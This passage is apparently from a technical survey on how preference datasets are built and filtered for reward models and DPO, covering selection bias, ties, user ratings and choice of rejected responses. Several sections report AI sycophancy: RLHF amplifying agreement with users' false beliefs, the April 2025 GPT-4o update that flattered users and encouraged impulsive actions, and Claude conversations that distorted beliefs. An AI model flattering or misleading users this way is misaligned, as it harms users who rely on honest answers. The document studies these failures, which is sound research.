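Small departures can matter when responses are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) examines whether removing a small fraction of votes, such as 1%, reorders a Bradley–Terry ranking, and finds that removing very few can change the top of the ranking. If so, a modest change in which items are compared with each other could also change it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) provides a direct observation from a different task, predicting the outcomes of events. The candidate outcomes came mostly from the model's own predictions, and the fitted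 order differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments suggest that optimisation difficulty is often a more pressing problem for developers. Methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than the paper's theory predicts because they were hard to train, and optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of target did.

The sampler matters even when it doesn't change the ranking, because RLHF uses the size of reward differences as well as their order. Suppose response 1 beats response 2 60% of the time, 2 beats 3 60% of the time, and 1 beats 3 90% of the time. These preferences are strongly transitive, so every sampler gives the same order. The fitted reward gap between responses 1 and 2 is 0.76 under uniform sampling and 0.50 when the sampler draws responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. At $\beta=0.1$,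 RLHF multiplies the odds of response 1 over response 2 by about 1,900 in the first case and about 150 in the second.

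## When entry into the dataset depends on the response or the label

The accounts so far differ on what rejected responses represent, but they all assume that the recorded comparisons are a fair sample of the ones labellers made. That assumption can fail because dataset builders often discard records after labelling, and users of a deployed chatbot choose which answers to rate. If a record's chance of entering the dataset depends on which response won, a method can learn a preference that no labeller has.

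### Selecting pairs and selecting outcomes

Let $s(y,y')$ be the probability that a comparison enters the dataset when $y$ beats $y'$. Among the records that remain, the log-odds that $y$ is the chosen response are

$$\log\frac{P(y\succ y')}{P(y'\succ y)}+\log\frac{s(y,y')}{s(y',y)}.$$

If entry depends only on the pair, the second term is zero and a Bradley–Terry fit is unaffected, provided the model holds.

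Suppose that labellers are indifferent to length, but the builders keep 90% of the comparisons that the longer response won and 60% of the others. If each side wins 100 of 200 comparisons, the dataset contains 90 wins for the longer response and 60 for the shorter one. The longer response appears to win 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it about 0.41 points (log 1.5) higher. At $\beta=0.1$, RLHF then multiplies the odds of a longer answer over an equally good shorter one by about 58.

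Density-ratio methods have the same problem. They should estimate a ratio of 1 for longer responses, but in these records longer responses make up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. Direct imitation learning therefore estimates a ratio of 1.5, and DDRO, which compares the chosen responses with the chosen and rejected responses combined, estimates 1.2.

Case-control studies also select on the outcome, but this does not distort their odds ratios if a person's chance of entering the study depends only on the outcome, as Islam and Latif (2026) state in *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis*. In Pearce's example of the 20,000 women, the odds ratio is 2.25. If investigators recruited 90% of the exposed women who fell ill but only 60% of the unexposed women who did, they would report 3.38. The length filter breaks the condition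 in the same way, because entry depends on both the label and a property of the response. A builder who keeps extra wins for whichever response appeared first does no harm if the order was random, because the rule then favours each response equally often.

A poor fit can sometimes reveal the problem. With short, medium and long responses, the filter adds 0.41 to each of the three match-ups, but in any set of scores the gap between short and long must equal the sum of the other two gaps. If the three lengths are equally common, the fitted scores rise by 0.27 from short to medium and again from medium to long. With only two lengths, the model fits perfectly even though the reward is wrong.

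### Ties and clear margins

People who build preference datasets often drop ties. Whether this is harmless depends on how ties arise. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares two classic models. In the Davidson model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and the odds of winning against losing still equal the ratio of the two responses' strengths. In the Rao–Kupper model, a labeller forms a noisy impression of the difference between the responses and calls a tie if that difference seems smaller than a threshold, so the odds of winning against losing no longer equal the ratio of strengths.

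Responses C and A from the earlier example have strengths of 4 and 1. The table gives the odds that C is the chosen response, assuming labellers call a tie a third of the time when two responses are equally good.

| Treatment of ties | Davidson | Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 4 | 6 |
| Make labellers pick, so that they toss a coin | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Dropping ties is therefore harmless under Davidson's model but exaggerates the difference under Rao–Kupper, while forcing a choice understates it under both. Records that include ties can help a developer choose between the models, because Davidson predicts ties in 29% of comparisons between C and A and Rao–Kupper predicts 22%, but such records are scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the bias in measured preference strength and proposes a correction, but had no human-labelled dataset with ties to test it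 on.

Keeping only comparisons with clear margins works like dropping Rao–Kupper ties with a wider threshold. As the threshold rises, the odds of C over A climb from their true value of 4 towards its square, 16. The learned reward difference can therefore at most double, and doubling it has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$. If the threshold is the same for every pair, the better response still wins more often in each pair. But the threshold may vary. If labellers express more confidence when the longer response wins, filtering by margin also favours comparisons that the longer response won.

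A stricter rule keeps a record only if the labeller chose the response that a reward model scores higher. Since the reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time, all the remaining records for that pair show the same response winning, even if labellers preferred the other one in 70% of comparisons.

### Weighting the records that remain

Inverse-probability weighting weights each record by one over its chance of entry. In the length example, the 90 wins for longer responses each get a weight of 1/0.9 and the 60 wins for shorter ones each get 1/0.6, which brings both totals back to 100. Only the ratio of the two chances matters for fitting a reward model, so weights of 2 and 3 would work equally well.

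The method requires every record's chance of entry to be known and above zero. If the builders had discarded every win for a shorter response, no weight could restore those wins. Very small chances also cause problems, because a record with a 1% chance of entry gets a weight of 100, and a few such records can dominate the fit.

Dataset builders who apply their own filter can meet these requirements by logging what they discard. Epidemiologists often don't know the sampling fractions, so Islam and Latif propose estimating the disease's prevalence from outside data on the population's other characteristics.

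When ratings are voluntary, nobody sets the probability that a given turn enters the dataset. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. In about 6,300 conversations totaling roughly 36,000 turns, they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns (0.6%). Suppose 120 of those 200 ratings were positive. Without assumptions about the unrated turns, the share of all turns that satisfied the user could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.8%.

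When few users leave ratings, the ranking of responses is distorted only if the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' rating rates varies between responses. If satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 2% of the time, whatever the answer, the log-odds of a thumbs-up fall by 0.69 for every response, a constant shift like the case-control intercept, and the ranking is unchanged. But if a compliment makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, complimentary answers gain 0.69 in log-odds over equally good plain ones.

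### When the reason for rating is hidden

Weights can correct for selection only if recorded information explains who rates. A user's mood or personal stake in the topic may affect both the decision to rate and the rating itself without appearing in any log. Economists have used the Heckman selection model for this problem since 1979. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) gives its two equations. In the first, a record enters the dataset when $z+u>0$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of features that affect entry and $u$ is standard normal noise. The second predicts the outcome from its own features plus another noise term, $v$.

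If $u$ and $v$ have correlation $\rho$, the outcomes that enter the dataset are a biased sample. Among them, $v$ no longer averages zero. Its mean is

$$\rho\,\tau\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $v$, $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance of entry. The fraction, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is 0.2 when the chance of entry is 90%, 0.8 when it is 50%, and 2.8 when it is 0.6%, the rating rate in Cider Chat. With a correlation of 0.5, ratings collected at that rate would overstate satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. The correction estimates the ratio for each record and includes it in the outcome equation.

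To separate the ratio from the effects of ordinary features, the analyst needs a variable that affects entry but not the outcome. A developer could create one by asking a random half of users for a rating. The request changes how many people rate the answer but not how good it was, so a difference in average ratings between the two halves shows how willingness to rate is related to satisfaction.

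The correction depends heavily on such a variable. When Howe (2026) applied the Heckman model to machine-learning predictions in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, the prediction intervals covered the true outcome 88.9% of the time with such a variable and 40.3% without one. Howe also found that a flexible outcome network tends to absorb the correction unless training introduces it gradually. Reward models are also flexible networks, so they would probably need similar care. They would probably also need a version of the Heckman model for yes-or-no outcomes.

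### When silence is not dislike

Another approach models feedback and preference together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, learn from actions such as copying an answer. Users may like an answer without copying it, so a log of copies contains positives but no certain negatives. People also copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation, and this variation across tasks violates the "selected completely at random" assumption of positive-unlabeled learning.

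Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy happens exactly when the user likes the answer and is in a position to act on it. One network estimates the probability $p$ that the user likes the answer, and another estimates the probability $a$ that the user acts. If no copy occurs, the probability that the user liked the answer anyway is

$$\frac{p\,(1-a)}{1-p\,a}.$$

If $p$ is 0.8, an uncopied answer counts as 29% liked for a factual question with $a=0.9$ and 78% liked in a casual conversation with $a=0.1$. Training alternates between computing these shares and using them as soft labels to update both networks.

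Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these shares are correct. The data can't guarantee that, because they determine only the product $pa$. A copy rate of 8% could come from users who like 80% of answers and copy 10% of those, or from users who like 10% and copy 80% of those. The two networks take the same input and enter the likelihood only through their product, so exchanging them wouldn't change the fit. Separating liking from acting requires data from outside the copy log, such as a survey of users who did not copy.

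Wang and colleagues simulated users with three datasets of explicit ratings. They turned the ratings into likes and dislikes, and made the chance that a user would act on a response depend on its true rating. The table gives each reward model's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that it explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
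|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM led that naive treatment by about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the answers they liked, and by about 0.10 when they acted on 90%. Removing either of the method's two corrections lowered $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF to between 0.65 and 0.68. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with ImplicitRM's reward, the model scored 0.93 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. It scored 0.84 with the naive reward and 0.91 with the best alternative.

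These results show that the method can recover preferences when missing feedback is simulated, but not whether it can separate whether users liked a response from whether they acted on it in real logs. Wang and colleagues also assume that users copy only responses they approve of, which is wrong when someone clicks by mistake or copies a bad answer to complain about it.

### Findings missing from X-ray reports

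Medical reports have a similar gap, since a radiologist checking the position of a breathing tube may not mention a mildly enlarged heart. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, asked two radiologists to review images from the public CheXpert collection, and counted a finding as present if either considered it at least probable. The original reports left out 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs (11%), 21 of 55 cases of partial lung collapse (38%) and 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (44%). Counting a finding when only one radiologist saw it probably raises these rates.

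A model that learns from such reports learns to leave findings out. Kobayashi and colleagues' method, PU-DPO, has a second language model edit the first model's report into two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that doesn't. The version that mentions the finding should be chosen if the finding is present and rejected if it is absent. When the original report doesn't mention the finding, nobody knows which version should be chosen.

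Let $q$ be the share of all images that show the finding, $\ell_+$ the DPO loss with the mentioning version as chosen, and $\ell_-$ the loss with the omitting version as chosen. The PU-DPO loss is

$$q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reported}}[\ell_+]+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_-]-q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reported}}[\ell_-]\Big).$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 images show the finding and the reports mention 200 of them. Ordinary DPO would treat the other 800 as negatives, although 100 of them are positive. PU-DPO weights the 200 reported cases to represent all 300 positives. It adds up the loss for preferring omission over all 1,000 images, then subtracts the estimated share from the 300 positives, which leaves the loss for the 700 true negatives. This works if $q$ is correct and the reported cases resemble the unreported ones. Kobayashi and colleagues assume they do only within narrow categories, such as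 small effusions on the left side.

In a controlled test, up to 30% of the mentions were removed at random, and PU-DPO was given the true $q$. It still detected 76–77% of the findings at the highest removal rate, while detection by ordinary DPO fell steadily as more mentions were removed. A version of DPO designed for noisy labels did not solve the problem, because it gives less weight to records with unusually high loss, and omissions don't have high loss under a model that has learned to omit findings.

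On 500 real images judged by majority vote of five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings overall than ordinary DPO, although the sample was too small to establish a consistent improvement. It brought no improvement for enlarged hearts, the finding with the highest omission rate in the radiologists' review. Reported and unreported cases of that condition differed in a statistical test, which violated the correction's assumption.

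### Pairs that set agreement against correction

When a user states a false belief, a model can agree with it or correct it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) ask which comparisons teach a reward model to favour agreement. A comparison between two agreeing responses, or between two correcting ones, doesn't measure a preference for agreement. Only *mixed pairs*, with one response of each kind, can change the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses.

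Each of a prompt's mixed pairs contains one agreeing and one correcting response, and the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins summarises these pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. If it is positive, light optimisation against the reward makes the language model more sycophantic. This still holds when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit exactly, provided the average is large enough compared with the fitting error.

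The mean reward can favour correction even when labellers lean towards agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these pairs and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average log-odds of the agreeing response winning are then −0.09, so the mean reward favours correction.

The same average shows how selection can create sycophancy. Adding more mixed pairs without regard to which response won leaves the average unchanged. But if wins for the agreeing response are 1.5 times as likely to enter the dataset as wins for the correction, the average rises by 0.41 even if labellers are neutral. Shapira and colleagues attribute the tilt towards agreement to labellers' preferences, but a reward model trained on the filtered records would look the same as one trained on labels that favour agreement.

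One experiment tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. It added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge to factual questions, then compared reward scores for 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses generated for each. Public reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more frequent, while on the other prompts it made sycophancy rarer. The results support the link from reward to behaviour, but they can't show whether labellers or selection led the reward models to favour agreement.

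Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem, in which a user's hidden aims influence both their questions and their feedback, and recommends deliberately controlling such factors during data collection. Thumbs-up data always come from the person who wrote the prompt, while hired labellers can judge answers to other people's prompts.

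### Whether behaviour can reveal a user's bias

More data from the same users may not distinguish a preference from a bias. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. An observer sees the choices but not the results. A user with a static bias mistakes a fixed share of failures for successes, or of successes for failures.

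Suppose an option succeeds half the time and the user mistakes a fifth of failures for successes. The user experiences a 60% success rate and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method can tell the two users apart from their choices alone, however long the record. In their simulations, classifiers guessed right 50% of the time, with a margin of 0.3 points. The copy log has the same problem because it shows only the product of the rates of liking and acting.

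Unlike static biases, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. If an observer repeatedly makes a favourite option fail, an unbiased user will give it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types of user almost completely. A gentler version, which intervened only when the user chose the option freely, took 27 rounds. Forced failures reveal nothing about some static biases. Whether passive observation can detect confirmation bias is still unknown.

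Biechy and colleagues don't propose using this procedure in real products. They note that 16 engineered failures would drive people away and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. The simulations included no human users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.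 It also believed that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

This is good evidence that a reward based on voluntary ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a deployed model, but weak evidence about selection, because OpenAI did not report what share of users gave ratings, how those users differed from the rest, or whether agreeable answers drew more ratings from satisfied users. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

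Users may simply have liked the agreeable answers. In tests before the release, a small group of users appeared to like the new model, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Besides thumbs ratings, those tests used side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which don't depend on who volunteers a rating. If those two measures were also favourable, selection among raters can't be the whole explanation.

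In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions. These conversations received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than usual. Sharma and colleagues caution that rated conversations differ from general traffic and may over-represent problematic ones. The higher approval could mean that users like these answers more, or that users who like them are unusually likely to leave a rating.

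Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on synthetic prompts, so the result did not depend on which users chose to give feedback. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes ranked the more disempowering response higher. A company could measure how selection affects user ratings by requesting feedback on a random sample of conversations and comparing it with the feedback users volunteer.

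## Which rejected responses make a useful dataset

Dataset builders who generate many candidates must decide which rejected responses to store. They can keep ones that represent a natural distribution, such as the model's own output, or pick the ones the model learns most from. Either choice can introduce bias, so that even unlimited data lead to the wrong reward. It can also increase variance, so that the estimate is right on average but takes more comparisons to become precise. Finally, it can change the training dynamics, which are the path the model takes as training lowers the loss. This path matters because developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum.

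An experiment by Pukdee and colleagues shows the difference between bias and variance. They generated comparisons from known rewards, once with preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and once with preferences that no set of scores fits exactly. When they raised the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case and from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second. More data reduced the variance in both cases, but much of the remaining 6.6 points is bias, which more data can't remove.

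### A formula for the ideal rejected responses

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, derive the distribution of rejected responses that would lead DPO to a desired policy $\pi^*$. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference policy, which is roughly true when a developer has already fine-tuned that policy on the chosen responses. The rejected responses come independently from another policy, $\pi_l$. With independent sources, DPO learns the log ratio of the chosen source to the rejected one, so it reaches $\pi^*$ if

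$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\pi_l$ gives

$$\pi_l(y)=\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}},$$

where the constant $N$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

The rejected source should therefore resemble the reference policy, but produce fewer of the responses that the desired policy favours.

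In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reference policy is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the target is the RLHF optimum at $\beta=1$, which is (0.26, 0.32, 0.42). Under the formula, 71% of rejected responses are then A, 21% are B and 7% are C. Dividing the reference probabilities by these shares gives 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8, which match the true strength ratios of 1 to 2 to 4.

At $\beta=0.1$, reaching the same target requires rejected responses that are 52% A, 29% B and 18% C, almost the same mix as the chosen responses. DPO then raises the ratios between the chosen and rejected frequencies to the tenth power. Neither setting introduces bias, but C now beats A in only 53% of their comparisons instead of 80%, so measuring the difference equally well would take dozens of times as many pairs. "Ideal" here means only that the target is right, not that DPO reaches it quickly.

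Under the formula, training is also extrapolation, because the reference policy improves on the rejected source and DPO continues in the same direction. Won and colleagues show that, for any one pair, this requires the reference policy to favour the better response more than the rejected source does, and the target to favour it more still. But a single $\beta$ has to fit every pair in the dataset. If the rejected source is mainly worse at arithmetic, while the reference policy mainly needs to become more honest, no single $\beta$ will work.

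A developer can't apply the formula directly, because it requires the policy that training is supposed to find. Won and colleagues tested it by constructing the reference policy, the target and the rejected source. DPO came closer to the target than four other objectives did, as the theory predicts. With real data the target was unknown, so they compared reward-model scores. Mistral-7B scored higher when trained with DPO than with a version of DPO that omits the reference policy, both on UltraFeedback and on Magpie-Pro, another instruction dataset. They infer that the preferences describe how the target differs from the reference policy, not the target itself. But removing the reference policy also removes the penalty for straying from it, which could itself lower the scores.

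Other distributions of rejected responses also avoid bias. Pukdee and colleagues point out that rejected responses can come from almost any distribution if the chosen responses come from that same distribution multiplied by $e^{r}$ and rescaled. Ordinary labelled pairs also give the right reward when the Bradley–Terry model holds. A dataset builder can therefore choose the unbiased scheme that needs the least data.

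### Margin and connectivity

A reward model ranks two responses correctly if its error in estimating their reward difference is smaller than the true difference, or *margin*. Pukdee and colleagues combine this with the connectivity degree $\lambda$, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the rewards that matter at test time. For any threshold $k$, the share of test pairs that the model ranks correctly is at least

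$$P\big(\text{margin}\ge k\big)-\frac{D\,K}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant and $K$ depends on the complexity of the model and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Larger margins tolerate larger errors, and better connectivity makes the errors smaller.

They tested this with 16 items and a known reward between −1 and 1. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, widened the smallest margins and raised accuracy substantially when data were scarce. The benefit shrank with more comparisons.

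They then varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard by choosing each with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\alpha$ ranges from −16 to 16. At $\alpha=16$, a response with a reward of 1 is about 3,000 times as likely to be the rejected one as a response with a reward of 0.5. Nearly every comparison then involves the same few high-reward responses, so the data contain little information about the others. At $\alpha=-16$, the comparisons concentrate on the worst responses instead. Connectivity was low at both extremes. Accuracy was poor whenever connectivity was low, although high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy.

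To keep the target reward fixed in this experiment, Pukdee and colleagues had to change the chosen distribution along with the rejected one, so their easiest negatives were paired with chosen responses that were nearly as bad. The result is easy to misread because "easy negatives" usually means poor responses paired with excellent ones. The experiment measures variance while holding bias at zero, and doesn't test whether a builder should pair the best response with the worst.

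They also searched for the rejected distribution with the highest connectivity. Using it improved accuracy when margins were large but not when they were small.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) study which pairs of responses to send to labellers. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A comparison then provides information only about the features in which the two responses differ, so comparing two excellent but similar answers provides little. Their method selects pairs whose differences cover all the features well, regardless of the quality of the responses. It can select two bad answers, which is harmless because only labellers see them.

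Very large differences between responses also provide little information, because the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose two responses differ in one feature, and we want to know how much that feature matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is most informative when the better response wins about 92% of the time. A comparison with a 60% win rate provides about an eleventh as much information, and one with a 99.97% win rate about a twentieth.

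Which pairs are most informative can also change during training. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) study a simplified model in which each response is a number and the reward falls with its squared distance from the right answer. They compare ordinary pairs with pairs made of one random response and the best of $K$ others. When the policy's average answer is three standard deviations from the right one and $K$ is large, best-of-$K$ pairs provide about five times as much information as ordinary ones, according to their formula. When the average is close to the right answer, best-of-$K$ pairs provide at most three-quarters as much, because they contain fewer answers far from the average.

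### Four datasets and one test

To see whether margin and connectivity matter with real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset. Each model was a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback responses that a stronger reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
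|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP outperforms the two safety-oriented datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory because its comparisons are better connected to the test set. UltraFeedback performs best, with lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins. It also has an advantage because its training and test pairs come from the same kinds of prompts and the same pool of models.

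Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other differences, such as prompts and labellers. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but similar accuracy. The margins are also those the models learned, not the true ones. The comparison can help in choosing a dataset that resembles the intended use, but not in picking rejected responses for a given prompt.

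### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the chosen and rejected responses separately. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. In one set of runs, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one. In another, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in percent. The model scored 12.7 before DPO.

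| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. Better chosen responses also widen the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap separately. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points while keeping the chosen responses identical added 1.4 points to the win rate. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points.

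They explain this with the ratio of chosen to rejected probability, which DPO learns when the two kinds of response come from independent sources. The policy puts most of its probability where chosen responses are common, so changes in the rejected distribution elsewhere hardly affect it. This is plausible, but it depends on where the rejected distribution changes. For responses that are common among the chosen ones, doubling the rejected probability affects the ratio exactly as much as halving the chosen probability.

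Their second argument concerns training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. Early in training, DPO pushes the chosen responses up and the rejected ones down with roughly equal weight. Averaged over the model's own responses, the downward push cancels, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

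This leaves approximately fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a weak pull towards the reference policy. In the experiments, this kind of DPO scored 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, the scores were 19.0% and 18.7%. The argument requires a small $\beta$ and rejected responses independent of the chosen ones, so it doesn't apply when the model writes both candidates and a label determines which is rejected.

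Another result in the paper suggests that rejected responses matter more than its summary implies. When the model being trained wrote the rejected responses in 10% of the data, the win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. That gain is larger than the effect of changing the rejected response from high quality to the worst available, so which model wrote the rejected responses may matter more than their quality.

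Kim and colleagues also improved the chosen responses in two rounds. They sampled new answers, used a reward model to pick the best as the chosen response, and trained again. The first-round model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. The second-round model beat the first-round model in 52.1% and ordinary DPO in 58.6%. If these models followed a Bradley–Terry ranking, the first two results would imply about 55% for the last. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

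### Twenty-one pairings

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) tested how far below the chosen response the rejected one should score. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. From each batch they took responses at seven score levels: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They paired the levels in all 21 combinations, with the higher-scoring response as the chosen one, and trained four models on each combination, for 84 runs in all.

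The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates when the chosen response was the highest-scoring of the 200.

| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 deviation below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
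| 1 deviation above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 deviations above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing a rejected response that scores two standard deviations below the mean. This worked better than choosing the lowest-scoring response with all four models, though by only 0.7 points with the instruction-tuned Mistral. The exact level often matters little. With the instruction-tuned Llama, rejected responses anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it gave nearly the same result. The large losses come from pairs in which the two responses' scores are too close.

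This largely reconciles the experiment with Pan and colleagues' results. Their five responses per prompt came from several models, so even the top two probably differed more than two top-scoring responses out of 200 from one model. In both studies, once the gap is large enough, changing the rejected response further usually matters less than the quality of the chosen one. The instruction-tuned Mistral is an exception, because its win rate still rose by 5.3 points as the rejected response moved from the mean to two standard deviations below it.

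The usual pairing of the best response with the worst becomes less effective as the number of samples grows. Between 5 and 200 samples, win rates fell for the instruction-tuned Llama and the base Mistral, fluctuated for the base Llama, and rose slightly before falling for the instruction-tuned Mistral. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 about 2.7. Xiao and colleagues therefore took the rejected response from only five samples and the chosen one from all of them. With this rule, more samples generally improved win rates. At 400 samples, the instruction-tuned Llama's win rate was 49.1%, against 42.0% with the usual pairing.

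Pairs with the worst responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. There are several possible explanations. The worst of 200 responses may contain obvious faults, such as broken text, that the model rarely produces. The reward model may be least reliable at the extremes. Pairing the best response with the worst also exaggerates reward differences; for example, it turned the odds of C over A from 4 into 8. Under the distinction at the start of this section, exaggeration is a bias and learning to spot broken text is a matter of dynamics, but we can't tell the two effects apart from a win rate. If exaggeration is the main cause, raising $\beta$ should recover some of the lost performance.

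### What a benchmark gain leaves open

A model trained with the wrong reward can score higher on a benchmark than one trained with the right reward, so we can't conclude from a higher win rate that training recovered the labellers' reward. In the three-response example, RLHF at $\beta=1$ produces C 42% of the time with the true reward and 57% of the time with the distorted reward learned from best-against-worst pairs, so a benchmark that favours C would give the distorted version a higher score.

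A model can also improve without learning any reward. Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned model came within two points of their DPO model on UltraFeedback by imitating good answers. Many different rewards would also give the highest score to the same answer, so we can't infer from good answers which reward a model has learned.

Researchers who construct the reward themselves can measure the error directly. Won and colleagues measured the distance between the trained policy and a known target, and Pukdee and colleagues compared learned rewards with the ones that had generated the data. Repeating such a test with more comparisons can separate variance from bias, because only variance shrinks as comparisons are added. However, 16 items and a small network leave out most of what makes long answers difficult. A useful intermediate step would be to label language-model responses with a known reward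 model, then check whether training on different kinds of pairs recovers that model's reward differences on new responses.

### Where the lost probability goes

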